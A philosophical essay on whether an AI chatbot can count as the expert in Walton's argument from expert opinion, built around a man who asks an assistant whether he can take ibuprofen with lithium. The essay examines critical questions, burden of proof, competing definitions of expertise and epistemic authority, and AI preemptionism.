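# Whether an AI system can be cited as an expert in an argument from expert opinion

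## The argument from expert opinion and its six critical questions

An argument from expert opinion supports a claim by pointing to an expert who makes it. A patient tells her family that she needs an operation because the surgeon says so, or a town keeps a bridge open because an engineer calls it sound. Everybody reasons this way, since nobody can check more than a small part of what they rely on. Yet logic textbooks long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, under the name *argumentum ad verecundiam*. The name literally means "argument from modesty", because the listener gives way to avoid the presumption of contradicting a learned person. Most scholars of argumentation now treat the appeal as reasonable but fallible, and try to say what separates the good instances from the bad ones.

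People now also cite AI systems in this way. They ask a chatbot medical, legal and technical questions and pass the answer on to others as a reason to believe something. Whether an AI system can serve as the expert depends on what the argument requires of an expert. The most widely used account of these requirements comes from Douglas Walton, a philosopher who worked on such arguments in Canada from the 1980s until his death in 2020.

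Suppose that a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder has a headache, consults a chatbot, and tells a friend, "The assistant says I can take ibuprofen with my lithium tablets, so I can." This is dangerous because, according to the official drug information, ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, and lithium becomes poisonous at levels not far above the ones that help.

The assistant in the story is a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions by generating text. The model uses the question and the text it has produced so far to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software draws one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on a vast number of numerical settings. Training first adjusts these so that the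 model predicts the next piece of existing text, then adjusts them further so that it produces answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. Many assistants also generate working before the answer, or run a web search and add the results to the text from which the model continues. Without such a search, the assistant does not look up lithium in a table of interactions at any step. Because the draw is usually partly random, the same question can produce different answers on different occasions.

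### Walton's scheme

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, set out as premises and a conclusion with blanks to fill in, and accompanied by standard questions for testing any argument that fits it. Walton first published the scheme for expert opinion in 1989, and Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets it out again beside its successors. E is the source, D a domain of knowledge, and A the proposition in dispute. With the headache case filled in, it runs:

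- *E is an expert in domain D.* The assistant is an expert on how drugs interact.
- *E asserts that A is known to be true.* The assistant said that it is safe to take ibuprofen with lithium.
- *A is within D.* Whether the two are safe together is a question about how drugs interact.
- *Therefore, A may plausibly be taken to be true.* So the man may accept, for now, that he can take the ibuprofen.

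The man said only the second of these lines and the conclusion. He left his friend to supply the claim that the assistant is an expert in the right subject, which is the part most open to doubt. People often leave premises unstated when they cite doctors and engineers, and it usually does no harm, because the listener would grant them anyway.

In 2003, Walton and the computer scientist Chris Reed published a later version that explicitly states the rule connecting the premises to the conclusion: if E is an expert in a domain that contains A, and E asserts A, then A is true. Once the proponent (the person who cites the source) adds that E is such an expert and asserts A, the conclusion follows by modus ponens, which infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P".

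The argument cannot be a deductive proof, though it looks like one when put that way, because experts make mistakes. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, addresses this with a distinction from Bart Verheij, a researcher on computer models of argument. Strict modus ponens applies a rule that has no exceptions, while defeasible modus ponens applies a rule that has exceptions when nobody has yet found one in the case at hand, and its conclusion holds only until somebody does. Walton's example is a sentence that a logic textbook treats as a strict rule: "If he has a good lawyer then he will be acquitted." But the other side may have a better lawyer, or all the evidence. A strict logician would reply that in such a case the sentence was false from the start. Walton thinks that a speaker who says this means it with exceptions, and that an argument built on it can still be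 good enough to accept for now, though new information may defeat it.

For Walton, the rule creates a presumption that one should go along with the expert until somebody gives a reason not to. He does not want it read as a statistic about how often experts are right. Walton (2007), in *Visualization tools, argumentation schemes and expert opinion evidence in law*, allows that one such argument can be stronger than another, but finds numerical ratings generally not very useful. The worth of the argument depends on the point a discussion has reached, on who has asked what and who has answered.

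A disputed statue shows how new evidence can defeat the presumption that an expert's opinion creates. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a kouros, the ancient Greek type of statue of a standing youth. The geologist Stanley Margolis showed that magnesium had leached out of its dolomite surface. He concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, so the statue could not be a forgery. This was a respectable argument from expert opinion, but the marine chemist Miriam Kastner then produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. After that, Margolis's opinion no longer settled the matter, although he was still a geologist and the magnesium was still missing. Walton reports that the museum's label reads "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

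### The questions

A critical question is a standard question matched to a scheme. If a challenger properly raises one and the proponent cannot answer it, the argument lapses. Walton settled on the following wording for his six questions in 1997.

1. Expertise: "How credible is E as an expert source?" The challenger wants to know how much E really knows. A degree, a licence or years of practice would be the usual sort of answer for a person.
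2. Field: "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?" A distinguished heart surgeon may know nothing about tax law.
3. Opinion: "What did E assert that implies A?" The expert may have said something weaker, or said it about a different case, and the proponent may have stretched it.
4. Trustworthiness: "Is E personally reliable as a source?" This concerns character. An expert who knows the truth may still not tell it.
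5. Consistency: "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?" One dissenting chemist is a poor reason to believe what the other chemists deny.
6. Backup evidence: "Is E's assertion based on evidence?" Experts have hunches too, and a hunch deserves less weight than a result.

Walton puts three further questions under expertise: whether E is biased, whether E is honest, and whether E is conscientious. In the 2007 paper, however, he puts bias under trustworthiness, with the example of expert witnesses who shade their testimony to suit the side that pays them. That seems the better place for it, since a hired expert can know the subject perfectly well. In the same paper he cites work on witness testimony by David Schum and Jon Morris, who warn that people often confuse competence with credibility and draw bad inferences as a result.

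Walton arrived at the list by collecting real arguments, especially faulty ones, and working out where each had gone wrong. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, objects that a theory of argument should instead start from the purpose of arguments, which is to lead people to justified beliefs, and set its standards accordingly. Lumer argues that a catalogue of patterns from everyday practice does not show that people who follow them will end up with acceptable beliefs. This objection weakens the scheme as a guarantee much more than it weakens the six questions as a checklist of known errors, which is how Walton taught them to students. But the checklist covers the kinds of failure Walton had seen, and his examples involved human experts, so it may miss some of the ways an AI system can fail.

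### Two ways to defeat the argument

A challenger can attack an appeal to an expert without disputing the conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock illustrated this kind of attack with an example about colour. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. If the observer then learns that a red light is shining on it, its look no longer supports that conclusion, because white things also look red in red light. But the red light is no reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things look red in it too. Pollock called a consideration like the red light an undercutter, meaning a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion itself is false, such as seeing in daylight that the object is white.

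Walton applies the distinction to experts with an example. Bob is an expert in astronomy, the status of Pluto is a matter for astronomy, and Bob says that Pluto is not a planet, so presumably Pluto is not a planet. A critic then points out that Bob is not trustworthy. This undercuts the argument, because Bob's word no longer gives the listener a reason to believe anything about Pluto. But the criticism gives no reason to believe that Pluto is a planet, since untrustworthy people often say true things.

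In the headache case, the friend can make either kind of attack. If she shows that the assistant gives a different answer each time somebody asks about lithium, she undercuts the man's argument, though ibuprofen might still be harmless. If she reads him the warning from the official drug information, she rebuts it. He ought not to take the ibuprofen after the rebutter, whereas the undercutter only means he ought to find out whether it is safe.

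### Who has to produce the evidence

The scheme needs a rule for when merely asking a critical question defeats the argument. If it always did, a challenger could defeat any expert by asking "But is she reliable?", and if it never did, the proponent could ignore even reasonable questions. In 2005 Walton held that asking any of the six questions suspends the argument until the proponent answers. By 2007 he had made an exception for the questions about trustworthiness and consistency, which the challenger has to back with some evidence. The 2014 paper repeats the older rule and then replaces it a few pages later.

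The push came from computing. In 2001 Reed asked Walton whether the critical questions could appear as statements on an argument diagram, and Walton could not see how, because some of them defeat the argument merely by being asked and others do not. The answer came with Carneades, a computer model of argument with the name of an ancient Greek sceptic. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, turn each question into an extra premise and sort the premises by who must support them. An ordinary premise needs support from the proponent even if nobody challenges it. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and from then on the proponent must support it. An exception defeats the argument, but only if the challenger gives evidence that it applies. In Walton's version of 2014 the six questions come out like this:

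| Question | What the argument needs | Sort | If the challenger merely asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | E is an expert in the domain | Ordinary premise | The proponent must have support for it, asked or not |
| Field | A lies in that domain | Ordinary premise | The same |
| Opinion | E asserts A | Ordinary premise | The same |
| Backup evidence | E's assertion rests on evidence | Assumption | The proponent must now produce some of that evidence |
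| Trustworthiness | E is not personally unreliable | Exception | The argument stands until the challenger gives evidence of unreliability |
| Consistency | Other experts do not contradict A | Exception | The argument stands until the challenger gives evidence of a conflict |

The reasons for this sorting are practical. Experts typically base what they say on evidence, so a listener may assume they have done so, but if someone doubts it, the proponent should be able to show some evidence. The challenger has to show that an expert is unreliable because, as Gordon and colleagues observe, it is easier to produce an instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that none has ever occurred. Their general principle is that the burden belongs with the party who has better access to the evidence. Their 2007 version also treats the expert's credibility as an assumption, while the 2014 version relies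 on the ordinary premise that E is an expert. They call the sorting a policy choice that depends on the domain, so the model does not settle it in advance for a machine.

Walton illustrates an exception with two experts who disagree. Bob says A and Bill says the opposite. Both are experts in the right field and both have given evidence, so their arguments cancel out. This doesn't change if a critic says only that Bill is untrustworthy, but if she adds that Bill has lied in the past, his argument fails and Bob's prevails.

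The same example shows that the consistency question can be classified in two ways. In the table, disagreement among experts is an exception, which stops an argument from applying without giving a reason against its conclusion. In the story of Bob and Bill, it is a rebutter, a second argument for the opposite conclusion. The warning on the lithium fits both descriptions, because it shows that the assistant's answer conflicts with what experts say and is also a direct reason to think that the man should not take the ibuprofen.

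### Whether experts deserve the presumption

The scheme and its critical questions assume that an expert's word gives some reason to believe a claim. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2013) disputes this in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*. He argues that an appeal to an expert is weak unless the expert's saying something makes it significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts suggests it does not. His main evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, who did only slightly better than chance and much worse than simple decision procedures. He also cites evidence from medicine that later work overturns about two thirds of the findings in leading journals within a few years, and that one diagnosis in twelve is wrong enough to risk serious harm. Since nobody would trust a thermometer that is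 right 55 per cent of the time, he argues, we should not trust experts who do no better.

Walton replies that Mizrahi has attacked an incomplete version of the argument. Mizrahi's version infers p from a single premise, "Expert E says that p". It leaves out whether E is a real expert, whether p falls within E's field, and everything else covered by the critical questions. Inferring p from that premise alone is the fallacy that the questions are meant to prevent.

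Mizrahi anticipated this. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other scientists could not reproduce their result. Mizrahi points out that an argument citing them fits Walton's longer scheme as well as the short one and still has a false conclusion. The example is less damaging than it seems, because fusion is a subject for nuclear physicists. A challenger could have raised the field question on the day of the announcement, and the consistency question as soon as other scientists reported failed attempts.

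Mizrahi's other answer is that if the proponent shows that other experts agree and that evidence supports the claim, the listener accepts it because of the agreement and the evidence, and no longer because the expert said so. Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, concludes from this that the dispute is largely about words. Mizrahi counts something as an argument from expert opinion only if nothing besides the expert's word supports it. Walton would also call that argument weak, so the thesis amounts to the claim that weak arguments from expert opinion are weak. This seems mostly right, but Mizrahi's definition has its own problem. A patient who learns that her surgeon's advice rests on clinical trials has usually not read the trials and could not judge them if she did, so she is still taking an expert's word, now about the evidence as well.

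Part of Mizrahi's challenge survives. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, part of a later exchange, Mizrahi quotes his critic David Botting, who otherwise defends appeals to experts but cannot see how Walton could do without the requirement that an expert's assertion makes a claim more likely to be true than not. It is hard to see how Walton could, because calling the rule defeasible explains how it can have exceptions, but not why anyone should follow it in a field where the experts are guessing.

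How many fields are like that is an empirical question, and Mizrahi has less evidence than he needs. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, accepts that this evidence discredits expert predictions but not expert opinion in general, and forecasting an election is a very different task from knowing which drugs interact. Some of Mizrahi's own numbers weaken his case. If one diagnosis in twelve is dangerously wrong, the other eleven are not. Emergency staff at Cook County Hospital who relied on their own judgment recognised heart attacks with 75 per cent accuracy, which is worse than the 95 per cent they reached with a decision procedure but much better than his thermometer. Mizrahi also reasons that an expert who only matches a novice is no better than chance, because a novice guesses and a guess is right half the time. That holds for questions with two equally likely answers, but somebody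 who guesses at the cause of a chest pain will be right far less than half the time.

So the presumption has to be established separately for each field, and for many kinds of human expert it has been. The man with the headache has given his friend only the bare argument that Mizrahi describes, that something is true because the assistant says so. That argument is no stronger under Walton's scheme than it is for Mizrahi. The scheme treats the assistant's expertise on drug interactions as an ordinary premise, so he must give her some support for it before she asks him anything.

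## What makes a source an expert, and whether a machine can be one

The man with the headache might defend the premise that the assistant is an expert on drug interactions by telling his friend that it was trained on a large amount of pharmacology, or that it has always been right when he has asked about his tablets. Which of these supports the premise depends on what an expert is, and philosophers disagree about that even when the expert is a person.

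### Knowing more than other people

Much of the discussion starts from a 2001 definition by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He holds that an expert in a domain has extensive knowledge of it, meaning true beliefs, and can apply that knowledge successfully to new questions. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) finds that a language model can meet this definition. A model can draw on its training to answer a question nobody has asked it before, and DuVall thinks this is enough, whether or not the model has beliefs in the full sense. DuVall concludes that the definition works well enough for people but is too weak for machines.

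Goldman's wording is stricter than this suggests, because he requires the *successful* application of knowledge. An assistant that gives a fluent but wrong answer about lithium has not applied any knowledge successfully, and the friend wants to know whether this assistant tends to get such questions right.

The definition also requires an expert to have more true beliefs about the subject, and fewer false ones, than most people have. But *What Do Experts Know* points out that a student who has taken one chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people and is still not a chemistry expert. Raising the threshold to the 99.99th percentile would admit roughly 800,000 people worldwide, which may be about right for chemistry, but in the study of Hittite seals it would admit anybody who had read a book on them. A language model easily meets a comparative standard in almost every subject, since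 most people know almost nothing about most subjects.

Defining an expert by true beliefs also fits awkwardly with Walton's scheme. In *Arguments from authority and expert opinion in computational argumentation systems*, Walton and Koszowy (2016) trace an expert's credibility to knowledge of the field and competence in weighing that knowledge, shown in good judgment, rather than to a count of true beliefs. To count them, a listener would have to know which claims in the field are true, and then she would not need the expert. Goldman can fairly answer that he is defining expertise, and that how a novice recognises it is a separate problem. But the man has to defend the premise, and he can't do that with a definition he can't apply.

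### More evidence and better reasoning

The philosopher Thomas Grundmann replaces true belief with evidence. In the definition of 2025 that DuVall quotes, somebody is an expert in a domain at a given time if three things hold:

- The person has more evidence about the domain than the majority of people at that time.
- The person reasons from this evidence more reliably than the majority would.
- The person is sufficiently competent in the domain as a result.

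This account deals well with experts whose science later turned out to be wrong. Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe. He was an expert in his day, but he would not be one today with the same beliefs. Franz Gall, who judged character from the shape of the skull, was never an expert. He had more practice with skulls than anybody, but nobody can become competent at judging character from them.

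DuVall argues that a language model can satisfy all three conditions. The condition on evidence is harder to judge than it looks, because training runs a model through more pharmacology than any pharmacist could read but leaves only a set of numerical settings. A person who had once skimmed every journal and kept only a general impression would have seen a great deal of evidence, but we might hesitate to say that she still had it. A model has evidence in a more ordinary sense when a web search has just added the drug leaflet to the text it is continuing.

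DuVall illustrates the condition on reasoning with lead, which melts at about 327.5 degrees Celsius. If a user asks a model what would follow if lead melted at 100 degrees, the model can produce the consequences. It cannot have copied them from a table of melting points, so this is some evidence of reasoning. Most people could not do as much, and under Grundmann's definition a source only has to do better than the majority.

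Whether a source is an expert therefore depends mostly on whether it is sufficiently competent. The definition does not set a level of competence, though presumably it should be higher for lithium than for lead, because a wrong answer about lithium can poison somebody. DuVall insists that users must check competence separately for each model and each domain, since a model that is an expert on organic chemistry may not be one on algebraic combinatorics. People usually offer test scores as evidence of competence.

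In places DuVall is too generous. He claims that a person who defers to a model about her symptoms is justified in the same way as if she had looked them up with a search engine. But in a footnote a few pages earlier, DuVall notes that a search leads to pages of real expert testimony, such as the Mayo Clinic's symptom checker, and calls the difference important. The footnote seems right, because a person who reads the Mayo Clinic's page can cite the clinic, whereas with only the model's answer she has to cite the model.

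Grundmann also rejects defining experts by what they do for others. Defining them by their usefulness to laypeople fails because some experts explain things badly. It would also favor chatbots, which explain things fluently whether or not they are right. Defining them by their contributions to science fails because there are experts outside science, and because mathematicians have helped biology without becoming biologists. Grundmann still thinks that experts typically contribute to progress. DuVall argues that language models lack only this mark of expertise, because they do not take up open problems unless someone prompts them. That is a strange reason, because a mathematician who solves a problem that a colleague set her has still made progress in mathematics.

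### Whether an expert must understand the subject

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be experts at all. They are answering scholars who infer from the accuracy of these systems that people may sometimes have a duty to rely on them. They work within virtue epistemology, an approach that explains knowledge through the intellectual abilities and character of the knower. Set out in steps, their argument is:

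1. An expert in a field must stand in a certain relation to understanding of that field.
2. An expert must also show certain intellectual abilities.
3. AI systems do not stand in that relation to understanding.
4. AI systems do not show those abilities.
5. So no AI system is an expert.

Either premises 1 and 3 or premises 2 and 4 would be enough for the conclusion, so a critic has to find a fault in each pair. IBME's *New Publication*, a notice of the paper from a bioethics institute in Zurich, says that the argument also covers language models and that AI can hold at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

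Premise 3 has firm supporters. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe how a language model draws its answer word by word as a random walk on an enormous graph. They argue that nothing in the walk distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, and that a larger model only estimates the probabilities more finely. They conclude that the model has no beliefs and makes no judgments.

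The description accurately covers how the model draws each word, but leaves out how it arrives at the probabilities. To give the correct next line of a chemical calculation a high probability, a model might need something that works like a representation of chemistry. The walk would look the same from outside whether or not the model had one. One could also describe a chemist's lecture as a path through likely and unlikely words, but we couldn't learn from that description whether she understood chemistry.

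DuVall also argues that models cannot grasp or understand anything, and so accepts premise 3, but still counts some models as experts. These positions are consistent only if premise 1 is false, and DuVall argues against it with Grundmann's example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), who supposedly could see the right answer to a problem without having a proof. Grundmann reasons that if this is possible, someone can be an expert without understanding, even though experts usually do understand.

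Ramanujan is a weaker counterexample than he first seems. He often lacked proofs, but a person can understand a good deal of mathematics without being able to prove it. He filled notebooks with thousands of results and used some to find others, which is hard to do without some understanding of how they are related. DuVall's other example, chick sexers, is better. They can reliably sort newly hatched chicks into males and females while knowing nothing about chicken anatomy.

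Ferrario and colleagues could reply that a chick sexer is a reliable sorter but not an expert. That dispute is partly about a word, so it helps to ask what the premise has to do in the argument. If the claim is that this chick is female, the hatchery only needs the sexer to be right. Understanding matters when the question is new. A pharmacist who knows that ibuprofen makes the kidneys clear less lithium can work out that related painkillers are likely to do the same, and that a dehydrated patient is at greater risk. Someone who has only memorised a list of bad combinations can't answer questions the list doesn't cover.

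If a source understands its subject, a listener has a reason to expect it to be right even on questions whose answers nobody has checked yet. A source without that understanding may still qualify as an expert in an argument from expert opinion, but whoever cites it has to show instead that it is accurate on questions much like the one in dispute.

The other pair of premises depends on what "intellectual abilities" means. Some such condition is plainly needed. DuVall imagines Sam, who takes all his opinions on microbiology from a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, and happens to be right every time. Sam is not a microbiologist, because his success doesn't come from any ability. A model's success on thousands of new test questions is not luck of that kind, so if a stable power to get things right counts as an ability, premise 4 looks false. Many virtue epistemologists also require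 traits such as care for the truth. Premise 4 is more plausible on that reading, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because a pathologist who cares only about her fee may still be the best in the country. Whether a source cares about the truth belongs under Walton's trustworthiness question.

Ferrario and colleagues propose an alternative to the artificial expert, based on the theory of distributed cognition, which treats some thinking as the joint work of people and their tools. They argue that if a person successfully makes an AI system her own, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist working with software whose performance she understands would be a natural candidate. The proponent would cite the two together, and could support the premise with the radiologist's training. The man with the headache can't use this approach, because he has no knowledge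 of pharmacology to contribute.

*Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) adds a social condition. It follows the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, for whom becoming an expert takes outside recognition as well as accomplishment, and rejects the idea that a chatbot becomes an expert by solving problems in much the way people do. Grundmann's example of Ramanujan works better against this condition than it did for Grundmann. Ramanujan was an unknown clerk in Madras when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913, but his mathematics was already expert before Hardy replied. Recognition is good evidence of expertise, and often the only evidence a layperson has, but it does not seem to be part of expertise itself.

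### Epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is a source whose word on a subject gives a less informed person strong reason to believe it, unlike an officer or a judge, whose authority is to tell people what to do. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* notes that epistemic authority and expertise do not cover the same cases, and that people can rely on an expert without believing anything on her authority. According to Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, an expert must pass an absolute threshold and surpass most of the community, whereas an authority only has to be well ahead of the particular person who consults it. A second-year medical student may therefore be an authority for her grandfather on his blood pressure tablets without being an expert, while a professor of pharmacology is an expert but may not be an authority for an equally good colleague.

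Lange adopts a definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an authority for a person if its much better position makes it able and prepared to help her reach a goal such as true belief, and she correctly believes this about it. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify if authority depends on superior position and reliability rather than on having beliefs or intending to communicate.

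The philosopher Rico Hauswald goes further in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), revising the concept of epistemic authority so that it covers AI systems directly. Bell (2026) recounts his argument in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Hauswald starts from deference, or yielding to another's view, and finds that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or do not testify. Since authorities are what people defer to, he infers that an authority need not have beliefs or testify. On his revised account, a source that reliably indicates the truth qualifies as an authority.

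Lange supports this by arguing that AI systems intuitively seem to serve as authorities already, so the definitions that require beliefs must be wrong. This is close to circular, because a defender of those definitions would say that people are treating the systems as authorities by mistake, and the intuition alone can't settle who is right. Hauswald's account also makes a thermometer an authority, because it reliably indicates the temperature and does so better than anybody's skin. He may accept this, but then the word "authority" no longer separates a surgeon from a thermometer, and most of Walton's questions make sense only for the surgeon. Others want to keep more of the human concept. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, holds that only something that can be held accountable can be an authority.

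Bell instead objects that redefining authority does little to answer the questions that made people interested in it, such as which of two assistants to believe. Bell assumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so cannot literally testify, since on most accounts testimony requires an intention to communicate. Bell proposes keeping the existing concepts and reasoning about the system *as if* it were a human testifier. The method comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. One lists how the system and a human testifier are alike and how they differ, then applies to the system only those conclusions about human testifiers that depend on the likenesses.

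This suits the critical questions fairly well because each is about a particular property. We can ask whether other experts contradict the assistant even if it has no beliefs, but the question of whether it is honest may not apply to such a machine. The man can then say "the assistant is an expert" to mean that it resembles one in the respects that matter for lithium, and his friend can ask which respects those are.

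### Experts and instruments

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) criticizes an analogy that many people use when they compare AI with experts. According to the analogy, a patient who trusts a surgeon whose reasoning she can't follow may also trust an AI system whose workings she can't follow. Boisseau objects especially to the idea that experts and AI systems are both black boxes that deserve the same blind trust. In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to how easily people describe such systems as issuing diagnoses and making decisions.

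Boisseau is right that the opacity human experts share with AI systems proves little. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning still trusts him because he passed examinations and other surgeons could catch his mistakes. Lange notes the further difference that others can partly reconstruct a human expert's unstated reasons from the framework they share. At most, the analogy shows that opacity alone does not rule a source out as an expert.

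Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau has mistaken the purpose of the comparison. Its defenders want to show only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They find her objections unsuccessful, and add that AI is a new kind of case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. This last point seems correct, but the case isn't very new, since a hatchery can treat the chick sexer as a skilled professional and also measure her error rate as it would a sorting machine's. Their main reply does not help the man, however, because a comparison that establishes only authority does not support his premise that the assistant is an expert. He would have to rewrite the argument with a different first premise.

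Someone who cites an AI assistant could call it an instrument instead of an expert, but the usual grounds for trusting instruments don't transfer easily to AI. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), trust in a technology depends on its design, its calibration and its users' confidence in what it can do, not on its having authority. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, separates instruments that exploit a physical process, such as mercury thermometers, from those that carry out a procedure derived from theory, such as computer simulations. Scientists trust the thermometer because mercury expands with heat in a lawlike way, and the simulation because they have reason to trust the theory behind it. A deep learning system, such as a language model, gets its procedure from data, and nobody can yet interpret that procedure well enough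 to say in general where it will fail.

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, makes a similar point about measurement. The makers of a classical instrument fix in advance how it turns an observation into a quantity, then calibrate it against known standards. In an instrument that learns, this relation depends on the training data and the developers' choices, so two systems may measure nominally the same quantity in systematically different ways. Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such systems, but that this is a new kind of justification, which can't be reduced to trust in instruments or trust in experts.

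### Three forms the argument could take

The man can put his case in at least three ways. He can cite the assistant as an expert, using Walton's scheme. He can use a simpler scheme of Walton's, argument from position to know, in which one may accept A for now because the source is in a position to know whether A is true and asserts A. The standard example is a stranger who asks a local the way to the station. The local only needs to know the town, and a listener need only ask whether the source is in a position to know, whether it is honest, and whether it really asserted A. Or he can treat the assistant like a thermometer and argue that an instrument that measures this sort of thing accurately gave this reading. Walton's six questions apply differently to each form.

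| Walton's question | Expert opinion | Position to know | Instrument reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Kept | Becomes: does the source have access to the fact? | Becomes: how accurate is the instrument? |
| Field | Kept | Merges with the question about access | Becomes: does it measure this quantity, in this range? |
| Opinion | Kept | Kept | Becomes: what was the reading? |
| Trustworthiness | Kept | Kept, as a question about honesty | Lost, except for tampering or a maker's interests |
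| Consistency | Kept | Not on the standard list | Becomes: do other instruments agree? |
| Backup evidence | Kept | Lost, because access takes its place | Lost, because calibration takes its place |

An assistant that has the relevant record open, such as the man's prescription list, is in a position to know his dose, much as a clerk with the file in front of him would be. Position to know does not suit the question about ibuprofen, because nobody learns whether two drugs are safe together just by being in the right place. It is also odd to ask whether a machine is honest. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier, so nobody should believe it merely on its word. This difference makes some sense, because people believe a stranger about the station with no evidence of competence beyond his living there, and they have no comparable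 reason to believe a chatbot.

The instrument form works best for a system with a narrow task, such as marking possible tumours on a scan, where somebody can compare its output with biopsies. It has the advantage of not requiring beliefs, honesty or understanding. But it assumes that "this quantity" and "this range" have definite meanings, which they don't for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. It also drops the request for evidence, which is among the most useful the friend could make because the assistant may be able to point her to the official warning. For an open question put to a general assistant, the expert form is the least bad of the three, because it commits the man to more claims and so gives his friend more to ask about.

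### What to do with an authority's answer

Even if a source qualifies as an expert, or at least as an authority, the listener still has to decide what to do with her own reasons. Some philosophers, most prominently Linda Zagzebski, hold that the authority's judgment should replace them. Lange calls the corresponding view about machines AI preemptionism. According to the main argument for it, which is based on track records, a listener who is right less often than the authority does best by adopting its answers, and mixing in her own opinion can only make her less accurate.

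Letting an authority's answer replace all other evidence can lose accuracy when some of that evidence is more reliable than the authority. Suppose an authority answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and a user 60 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 42, and the authority will be right on 36 of those. A user who weighs both opinions properly will therefore side with the authority every time and lose no accuracy, though she will be less confident when they disagree (about 86 per cent) than when they agree (about 93). But suppose she also has a drug leaflet that is right 99 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 questions the leaflet and the authority will disagree on about 108, and the leaflet will be right on 99 of those. If she let the authority's answer replace all her other evidence, she would discard the more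 reliable source and get those 99 wrong.

A preemptionist can reply that the leaflet comes from a higher authority than the assistant, and that the replacement rule covers only the user's own amateur reasoning. She can add that people overrate that reasoning and would weigh it badly. Both replies have some force. But someone has to notice that the leaflet outranks the assistant, and a user who has stopped weighing anything will not notice this.

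Lange's own objections to preemptionism concern its effects on such users. They may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. Automated recommendations may come to shape what they see, so that they can no longer discover when the system is wrong. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict gets no reasons in return. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning. This is truer of an image classifier than of a current assistant, which often hedges and will set out reasons on request, though those reasons may not have produced the answer.

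Lange therefore treats an AI system's output as one contributory reason among the user's others. The user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, on any of four grounds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

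The first three closely match Walton's questions about field, reliability and consistency. The last is about what the listener knows, so it has no counterpart among Walton's six, which are about the source. It is useful in the headache case, where the man might know that he has kidney trouble and that he never mentioned it. Lange's list omits Walton's opinion and backup evidence questions, which chatbot users would do well to ask too.

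There is some tension in the proposal, since Lange says that the user simply defers if none of the four grounds applies. That is closer to a presumption with exceptions, as in Walton's scheme, than to adding up all the evidence. The difference may be small in practice, because Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for being an authority. The nearest are narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question an odd result. Someone who asks a general assistant about lithium at home usually has no clinician to check the answer, and it may be hard to say in what domain anyone has validated the assistant.

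## The field question and a source without a track record

Walton's field question, "Is E an expert in the field that A is in?", is usually easy to answer when E is a person. A pharmacist had to pass examinations across the whole of pharmacy to get her licence, so a customer who has seen her deal well with antibiotics can expect her to deal well with painkillers. If someone asks her about tax, she will probably say she is the wrong person to ask.

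The assistant on the man's phone answers questions about lithium, tax and Hittite seals in the same confident tone. Its makers trained it for all of these, and no examining board has licensed it for any. If his friend asks what its field is, the man could say "everything", which he can't defend, or "drug interactions", which only repeats the premise she is questioning. Without a licence to show her, he needs a track record, meaning past answers in the field that somebody has checked against the truth. People offer three different things as a track record: test scores, answers in real use that turned out right, and the record of an earlier version.

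### Where a model's competence ends

We guess at the limits of a person's ability from what we know about other people. Anyone who can follow a long logical argument can presumably count the mugs in a photograph. Such guesses go wrong for language models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote several hundred short questions that need no special knowledge and tried them on people and on 18 recent models. When they ranked 19 types of question by how well each group did, the two rankings were roughly reversed, with a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be an exact reversal. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for the models.

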